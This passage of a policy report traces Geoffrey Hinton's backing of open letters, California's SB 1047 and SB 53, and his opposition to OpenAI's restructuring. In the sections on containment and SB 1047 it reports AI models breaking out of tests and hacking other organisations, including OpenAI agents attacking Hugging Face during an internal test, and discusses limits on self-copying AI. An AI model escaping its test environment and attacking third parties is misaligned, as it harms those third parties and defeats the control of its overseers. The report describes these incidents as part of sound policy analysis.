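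The period before release matters more as companies use their best models internally. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Bengio and colleagues had asked for auditors to be present from the start, partly because developers often discover a model's abilities late.

### The right to warn

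Two weeks after the *Science* paper, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter but did not sign it.

The group formed around Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

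1. They will not forbid or punish criticism about risks.
2. They will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They will let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth was the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. The signatories argued that they needed it because ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. They may have overstated the gap in the law, since Whistleblower Network News cited the lawyer Stephen Kohn as saying that exceptions in about 45 states, including California, could protect someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe.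 Employees might still hesitate to rely on an exception that no court had applied to AI.

OpenAI replied that staff could already raise concerns in question sessions with the board and at leadership office hours, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Neither would help much if the complaint was about the leadership. Saunders, a signatory, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the company still hadn't made clear whether it might stop critics from ever selling their shares.

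Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, cited the letter that summer when they wrote to Altman with questions about OpenAI's treatment of its staff. No leading company appears to have adopted all four principles, but SB 53 gave some of the employees concerned legal protection that doesn't depend on their employer's goodwill.

### A report without recommendations

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific assessment of AI risks, which Bengio chaired. Ninety-six experts contributed to the resulting *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) compares the assessment to the reports of the UN's climate panel.

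Hinton was one of the report's senior advisers. It recommends no policies and carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent any individual contributor's views, so it isn't evidence that he supports a particular law. The contributors also state that they disagree on questions "minor and major". They included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who are known for doubting that AI will transform the world as abruptly as Hinton expects.

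Writing on the report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published on 29 January, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had achieved far better test results than any before it, so Bengio added a note about them at the front. The organisers published shorter updates between the main reports. Hinton remained a senior adviser for a November update on safeguards, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

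A few weeks after the first edition came out, US Vice President JD Vance spoke about the opportunities of AI at a summit in Paris. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* describes the speech as a sign that American policy was turning away from safety.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN. The lead organisers came from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy non-profit. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits AI must not cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

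More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, had signed the call for global AI red lines at its launch, according to SpaceDaily's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The number later passed 300. Hinton, John Hopfield, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton signed, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation.

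The campaign gives examples of red lines but doesn't endorse any particular one. Some examples concern what people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or run mass surveillance, and others concern what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without permission. A government can promise not to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, but enforcing a limit on self-copying requires a test that can show a model can't do it, and such tests are unreliable.

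Hinton had already endorsed more specific limits. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists him as a signatory of its March 2024 Beijing statement, whose proposed limits included restrictions on AI systems copying themselves and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The 2025 call was broader because it left such details to diplomats.

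eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* described a suggested sequence in which countries draft the lines, scientists publish standards for checking them, international forums endorse them, and a binding treaty follows. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted an uphill battle. Governments have not reached such an agreement. The campaign's own material shows how easy agreement is without enforcement: it notes that all 193 members of UNESCO had accepted a prohibition on using AI for mass surveillance. They had done so in a recommendation that binds none of them.

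### A ban with two conditions

A month later Hinton signed a much stronger statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably.

Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. The other signatories included Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. More than 1,500 people had signed when BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. No leader of a major AI company was among them that month.

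Neither condition includes a test for whether it has been met. The three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award disagree about whether the danger is real, so a broad consensus that superintelligence is safe could take decades. Public support could be measured by a referendum, a legislative vote or an opinion poll, and the publics of different countries might disagree. In practice, the statement asks for an indefinite ban. Supporters can reply that this is the right default for a technology that might kill everyone, and that companies should have to persuade people before building it. No government has imposed the ban.

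### Containment

The most recent document, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), responds to disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reported that one of Meta's models had also hacked another company and that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

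The letter appeared on 13 October with 420 signatories, many of them computer security specialists. They recommended that organisations building or testing models capable of hacking *airgap* them by default, meaning disconnect them from the internet. They also recommended that an international body set standards for safely giving such models more access, and that developers be required to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make the failures public.

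The letter gives the proposed international body no power to inspect, fine or close anything. The body would be more like the UN's aviation agency, which sets standards and leaves national governments to enforce them. Press coverage made it sound tougher. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, used the word "regulator", and Reuters said in its headline that the body would enforce standards. Hinton had supported a more powerful version in September 2024, when he signed the Venice statement from the same series of dialogues. Its signatories wanted an international body that would eventually prevent the development of dangerous models, according to Fortune (2024).

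Some security firms argue that testers can measure a model's abilities only under realistic conditions, The Next Web reported, and an airgapped test may miss an ability that appears once the model is online. The signatories partly accept this, so they also want standards for connected models. Starting with an airgapped test is still safer, because any mistakes stay contained.

LeCun didn't sign the letter, although its signatories take his explanation seriously. They write that the incidents could be seen either as a failure of alignment or as an "irresponsible lapse" in ordinary security, and that the remedy has to deal with both. A month earlier, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal means of enforcement. The scientists consider voluntary promises inadequate, but the body they want doesn't exist yet.

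### How the demands hardened

| Date | Document | Main demand | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Treat extinction as a global priority | Nothing |
| October 2023 | *Managing extreme AI risks* | A third of research budgets for safety; audits, safety cases, liability | Exceptionally capable models without adequate protections |
| June 2024 | Right to Warn | Companies let staff speak about risks | Gagging agreements and retaliation |
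| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | None | Nothing |
| September 2025 | Call for AI Red Lines | International limits by the end of 2026 | Uses and abilities that governments would choose |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition with two conditions | All development of superintelligence |
| October 2026 | AI and cybersecurity letter | Airgapping, common standards, public incident reports | Connecting hacking-capable models to the internet by default |

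The demands grew tougher overall, though not steadily. The 2023 paper would already have let governments halt development, but it would have allowed companies to build more powerful systems if they could show that the risks were acceptable. The biggest change since then came with the superintelligence statement, which would bar companies from building superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied. The 2026 letter is narrower than either, and a government could act on it next month.

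### Extinction and present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who says Google fired her in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, objects to the attention given to the risk of extinction. She thinks it draws scrutiny away from what companies are doing now, such as selling biased systems and exploiting workers. She has also pointed out that some of the people warning about extinction had put billions of dollars into the same companies. TIME reported that the pause letter had already met similar criticism.

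Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and another former Google employee, criticised Hinton personally in May 2023, saying he hadn't supported colleagues like Gebru when they took risks to criticise Google. Hinton had told CNN that month that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker's complaint about his record is fair, but it doesn't bear on whether his warning is true.

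Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. Bengio and colleagues also reject the choice between addressing present harms and future ones. The one-sentence statement proposed no measures, but theirs could help with both. Auditors with access to a model can check it for racial bias as well as hacking skills, and liability would help people whom AI harms today.

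In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments testing whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about catastrophic risks remained just as worried about present harms. But the critics were also talking about politicians' time and research money, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry and which the experiments didn't measure.

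### What the companies gained by signing

Other critics saw the company signatures on the 2023 statement as publicity or as an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A product that might end the world sounds impressive to investors, and rules can protect large companies from small ones. If complying with a licence costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half.

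The charge that the companies signed for publicity is plausible, since signing required nothing of them. The case that they sought regulatory capture is weaker. All three chief executives signed the 2023 statement, which proposed no rules, but none of them signed the later, more specific red-lines call or, at its launch, the superintelligence statement. If they had wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors, these were good opportunities to ask for it. They may prefer light or voluntary rules that they help to write, like the White House accord, which would also be a form of capture.

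Neither charge fits Hinton very well, since he signed after leaving Google. The *Science* paper also proposes limiting the harm to small developers by applying the strictest scrutiny to a few models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers and sparing small, predictable models.

### Agreement on very few words

The 2023 statement gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, so people could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% over a century or thought disaster was likely within ten years. Altman and Hinton both signed, and by the end of 2024 Hinton was supporting a legal challenge to Altman's plans for OpenAI. Bannon and Bengio presumably disagree about most things other than superintelligence.

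The May 2023 statement was short, but it made fear of extinction from AI harder to dismiss as a fringe view, because the heads of three leading laboratories signed it. A list of signatories can't show how common a view is, though, because it leaves out the people who declined to sign or were never asked. Katja Grace's survey has faults, but it is better evidence of what AI researchers think.

The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a demand clear enough for people to disagree with. But its signatories haven't said who would enforce the prohibition or how an inspector would distinguish a forbidden project from an ordinary new model.

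## Why did Hinton back California's SB 1047, and what became of its ideas?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses of California's legislature passed the final version in late August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed a weaker successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

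Hinton supported the bill because he didn't trust competing companies to take enough care unless the law made them. He had already played an indirect part in the debate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its June analysis of the bill with a passage from the Right to Warn letter, which Hinton had endorsed two weeks earlier.

### What the bill required

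The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so a start-up that adapted another company's model for $1 million would have had no such duties.

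The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered other harms of similar gravity, and damage on that scale by an AI acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill therefore addressed both of Hinton's main fears, misuse and AI acting on its own.

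A developer had to:

- protect the model from theft and misuse before training began, build a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol, with secrets removed;
- test whether the model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests;
- hold back any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
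- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them.

The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights didn't need a way to switch off other people's copies. Companies that rented out very large amounts of computing power also had to check who their customers were and whether they meant to train a covered model.

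Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. The largest fines applied when a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the caps would be $50 million and $150 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

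The bill's standard was "reasonable care". If a company's model caused a disaster, the company would have been liable only if it had failed to act as a careful developer should. A court would have judged this partly by comparing the company's precautions with those of others making similarly powerful models.

Under the whistleblower rules, developers couldn't stop employees from telling the attorney general or the labour commissioner about a violation, or about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had broken no law. The rules counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks as employees. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel and update each complainant every month.

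### The letter of 7 August

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". It pointed out that the bill had no licensing system, didn't require companies to get a government agency's permission to train or release a model, and had companies assess their own risks.

All of that was true, but it made the bill sound milder than it was. A company that judged its own model safe and released it might later have to defend that decision in court. Opponents worried much more about that than about paperwork. The professors were also defending a tougher draft than the one that passed. On 15 August Wiener accepted amendments that replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, dropped the threat of perjury charges and removed a proposed new state division.

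Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction. The professors replied that, if so, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable" for reducing them. This reply isn't fully convincing, because audits and lawyers cost money even if the danger is imaginary, and a company might reasonably fear being sued over a crime someone else committed with its model. Their better argument was that the risks were probable enough to justify testing, even though nobody knew exactly what form they would take or when.

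The professors gave several reasons why the bill wouldn't drive companies out of California. It applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its customers in the world's fifth-largest economy. The $100 million threshold exempted nearly all start-ups, and the large companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required. The professors added that European and Chinese rules were stricter.

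The point about headquarters is convincing, but a company can stay in a market and withhold one product from it, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models out of the European Union. The point about existing promises is weaker than it looks, because a law that requires what companies already do adds little burden but also changes little. It is useful when a company breaks its promise, as OpenAI did with the computing power it had pledged to its Superalignment team.

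The letter also compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which regulation has made much safer, and blamed Boeing's failures partly on regulators who let the company check itself. Bengio and colleagues "strongly" endorsed the whistleblower protections. They would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was deadlocked, and the Supreme Court had just made it harder for federal agencies to interpret vague laws.

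In a separate statement that Wiener's office circulated, Hinton called the bill a sensible way to balance AI's promise against its risks and said that the law needed "real teeth". This is slightly at odds with the letter's description of the bill as "remarkably light-touch", though both can be true of a bill that imposes few duties and punishes companies heavily for neglecting them.

In September, around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies published their own statement of support. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* lists Hinton among the signatories as a former member of Google Brain. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the Superalignment team, signed too.

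### The case against the bill

TIME reported that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was among the bill's most prominent opponents. He argued that governments should regulate how people use AI, not research and development. This fits his wider view that nobody is close to building a machine that could take over. If he is right, the bill would have imposed costs to prevent a takeover that wasn't going to happen, although its rules on weapons and cyberattacks didn't depend on that risk.

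Fei-Fei Li thought the bill would hurt universities and small developers, who build on models that large companies publish. Universities themselves would have fallen far below the bill's thresholds, so her argument depended on large companies publishing less for fear of liability, which was also the main worry of open-weight developers. TIME noted that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in Li's start-up, which is relevant but doesn't refute her argument.

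OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the August amendments, concluded that the final version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Because the companies most affected disagreed, it is hard to describe the bill as either favoring the big laboratories or threatening their survival.

Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom and called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. AI systems that broke into other companies' computers by themselves were fairly described as hypothetical in August 2024, but not after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In KQED's report on the attack, a campaigner named Calvin called it the first very big example of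 a highly capable model breaking out in a way that harmed a third party. Mass casualties caused by AI, which the bill was also meant to prevent, remain hypothetical.

Both sides claimed public support. The bill's sponsors said 77% of California voters supported it, in a press release quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. A poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce found only 28% in favour. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill before a pollster described it, so their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

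### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill but also rejected some of its opponents' claims. He disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, accepted that California might need to act alone, and wrote that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the public would have "a false sense of security". Taken alone, this is a reason to widen the bill, which the companies lobbying him would have liked even less. The bill would also have let a state agency change the threshold of 10^26 operations from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum.

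Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The setting matters a great deal for a program that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but less for the harms in SB 1047, because a terrorist doesn't need a model installed in a power station. A general-purpose model that helps with homework can also help someone write malicious software.

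### How well does counting operations work?

A big advantage of basing a law on the number of training operations is that a company knows before it starts training whether the law will apply, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. But the number of operations is a poor guide to those abilities, and becomes a worse one every year.

In June 2024 a RAND researcher told TIME that no existing system would have met the bill's definition, which was written for the next generation. But Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Many had used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). backslashN added that the figure includes the training that follows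 the initial text prediction. Another commenter there guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26.

SB 1047 would therefore have missed most of the year's models from one of the world's leading laboratories. Part of the reason is that training algorithms keep getting more efficient, by a factor of 2.5 a year on the estimate in Hinton's *Science* paper. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would need far fewer two years later:

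10^26 / 2.5² = 1.6 × 10^25

The cost threshold had a similar weakness. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. If chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, as the same paper estimated, that run would cost about $99 million a year later, and the bill would no longer cover it.

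Newsom was right that the threshold would let dangerous models through, but he expected them to be specialised, and the models in Kaplan's statement are general-purpose. SB 53, which he signed, has the same flaw because it also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company whose largest model exceeds that number has to publish a safety framework, but it can release its other models without the reports the law requires for frontier models. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and it can designate smaller models as well. Its threshold would still cover the model in the first calculation.

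The alternatives also have problems. A threshold based on a company's revenue is easy to check, but would miss a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and no revenue. Kaplan discusses *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training. It tracks ability more closely than a count of operations, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Much of a model's skill at hacking could come from that stage. A combination would probably work best, with a low compute threshold to identify companies early and tests of each model to determine how strict the rules should be.

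### Did rejecting the bill come to look like a mistake?

The professors said that removing the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake", and predicted that this would become more evident "within a year", once companies had released the next generation of models.

By August 2025 there was some evidence for this. Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI had taken similar precautions with a new agent. These were signs that the risks were growing, but also that two companies would act without being forced to, as the bill's opponents had said. Nothing had happened by then that SB 1047 would clearly have prevented.

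The strongest evidence came 23 months after the letter, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The state decided that the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Under SB 1047, it would have been enough that a model acting on its own had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An attack by hundreds of agents on a company that stores other companies' models would have had a good chance of qualifying, if OpenAI's model was over the compute threshold. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report it to the attorney general.

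It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on risky uses exempted "reasonable evaluation", and this was an evaluation. But the duty to take reasonable care began before training, and a fine of 10% of the computing cost might have persuaded OpenAI to check its test environment more carefully. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. Wiener is not neutral, but the record supports him on incident reporting. The professors predicted the right direction but gave too early a date.

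### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, for advice. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies he had just rejected, but said little about legal liability. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems.

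| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million | Mostly |
| Harm addressed | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Narrower |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required, and the company must follow it | Yes |
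| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required | No |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2026 | None | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Weaker |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Much weaker |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees whose job is to assess or manage risk | Narrower |
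| Checks on customers who rent computing power | Required | Not required | No |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 also added requirements that large developers publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of their internal risk assessments, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. Employees who win a retaliation case can recover their legal fees.

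The biggest change is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to do what they said they would, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a company had been careful enough. A company that writes a vague plan therefore faces little legal risk under SB 53. The largest fine for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

Hinton's side lost most on whistleblower protections, the part of the bill the professors had praised most warmly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the loss to late amendments that narrowed who was eligible for protection. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may not qualify. In an earlier report, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributed the weakening of the whole bill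 to technology industry lobbying.

There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed. A law that forces companies to reveal what they know can help lawmakers write a better one later. The paper also says that California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case shows why this matters, because the state can't learn from incidents that its definition leaves out.

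### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act kept SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The negotiations cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, with $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws about transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

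Hinton's best-documented part in state legislation is still the 2024 campaign, but his argument that companies in a race can't be left to restrain themselves has spread to the people who wrote these laws. In September 2026 the five lead sponsors in the three states, including Wiener, published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on the laboratories to negotiate limits on their pace of development, with outsiders checking compliance. Although they had just legislated on the problem, they wrote that coordinated limits of this kind were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act.

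California is now considering stronger measures than SB 1047. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits". SB 1047 would have required annual audits. Lawmakers now also want to station independent auditors inside AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

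### The fight over federal override

A federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state laws on the same subject. Under its own terms, SB 1047 would not have applied wherever federal law pre-empted it. Companies say they can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Supporters of the state laws answer that Congress hasn't offered anything to replace them.

Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but removed it from a budget bill before the Senate passed the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Later that year Donald Trump turned to an executive order, a draft of which would cut funding to states with laws like SB 53, The New Republic reported. The draft called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". Wiener called the order outrageous and proposed SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband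 Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had cited the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it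 within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected too. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The draft's audit requirements are stricter than those in any version of SB 1047, and the 2024 letter said federal rules would be better than state ones. Someone who shares Hinton's worries could reasonably accept the trade if the audits had real consequences. The three-year freeze is harder to accept, because California would have to set aside its new proposals just as the models were becoming more dangerous. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

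## Why did Hinton oppose OpenAI's restructuring, and what did the opposition achieve?

In September 2024, news broke that OpenAI wanted to free its business from the control of its founding non-profit. Hinton objected that OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax benefits as a charity, and that letting it abandon the promises would send a bad message to other companies. OpenAI gave up its original plan in May 2025 and completed a milder one that October. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and to stop the release of a dangerous model, but it lost both the right to govern AGI and its claim on most of the profits if OpenAI became enormously rich.

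### What OpenAI promised in 2019

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015 because they didn't want Google, which answers to shareholders, to be the first to build AGI. Its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Donors gave it $130.5 million, but by 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions for computing power and staff. A charity can't sell shares, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. It also put the subsidiary under restrictions, which Not For Private Gain (2025), the campaign whose open letter Hinton signed, collected from the company's own statements:

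- The charity's board controlled the subsidiary and had a legal duty to the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake.
- Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit above the cap belonged to the charity.
- Only a minority of directors could own part of the subsidiary, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
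- The charity would govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft, the main investor, had no right to it.
- Under its Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and would help that project instead.

OpenAI capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

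Altman told Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission, but the charity evidently had less power over its company in practice than on paper. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. He returned, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI published its proposal on 27 December 2024. The subsidiary would become a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The new corporation would run the business itself. The charity would receive shares in it and spend the proceeds on health care, education and science.

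The restructuring would have changed who could sue OpenAI. Directors of a charity must advance its purpose, and a state attorney general can sue them if they don't. For OpenAI, the attorneys general were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it keeps its assets. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they have little reason to demand less profit.

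The proposal would therefore have removed the charity's control, the enforceable duty to the public and, by default, the charity's right to govern AGI. OpenAI didn't say whether the company would keep an independent board or the promise to assist a safer project. According to news reports, recent investors had made their funding conditional on removing the profit caps.

### Hinton's three interventions

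Two days after OpenAI published the plan, the youth advocacy group Encode filed an *amicus brief* (a submission from someone who isn't a party to the case) in Musk v. Altman. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Encode asked the judge to block the conversion until the court had decided the case.

Hinton gave a short statement, which Encode (2024) issued with the brief, but he didn't write the brief itself. He said OpenAI had made safety promises in its charter and received "numerous tax and other benefits" from being a non-profit. He said that "allowing it to tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field.

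Hinton's allies made more alarming arguments than he did. Stuart Russell warned in the same press release that the board was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI "from exposing humanity to existential risk". Encode argued that the public needed a board with a duty to put safety before profit and the power to act in an emergency. Hinton probably agreed with both, but his own statement was about broken promises. That made it easier for people who doubt the risk of AI takeover to support him, since even LeCun could agree that a charity should keep its word. But an organisation may have good reasons to change a structure that no longer works, and Hinton's statement didn't address OpenAI's.

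In March 2025 the judge refused to block the conversion. Booth explained in TIME's *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In* that the decision depended largely on whether Musk had legal standing to bring the claim. Standing was not an obstacle for the two attorneys general.

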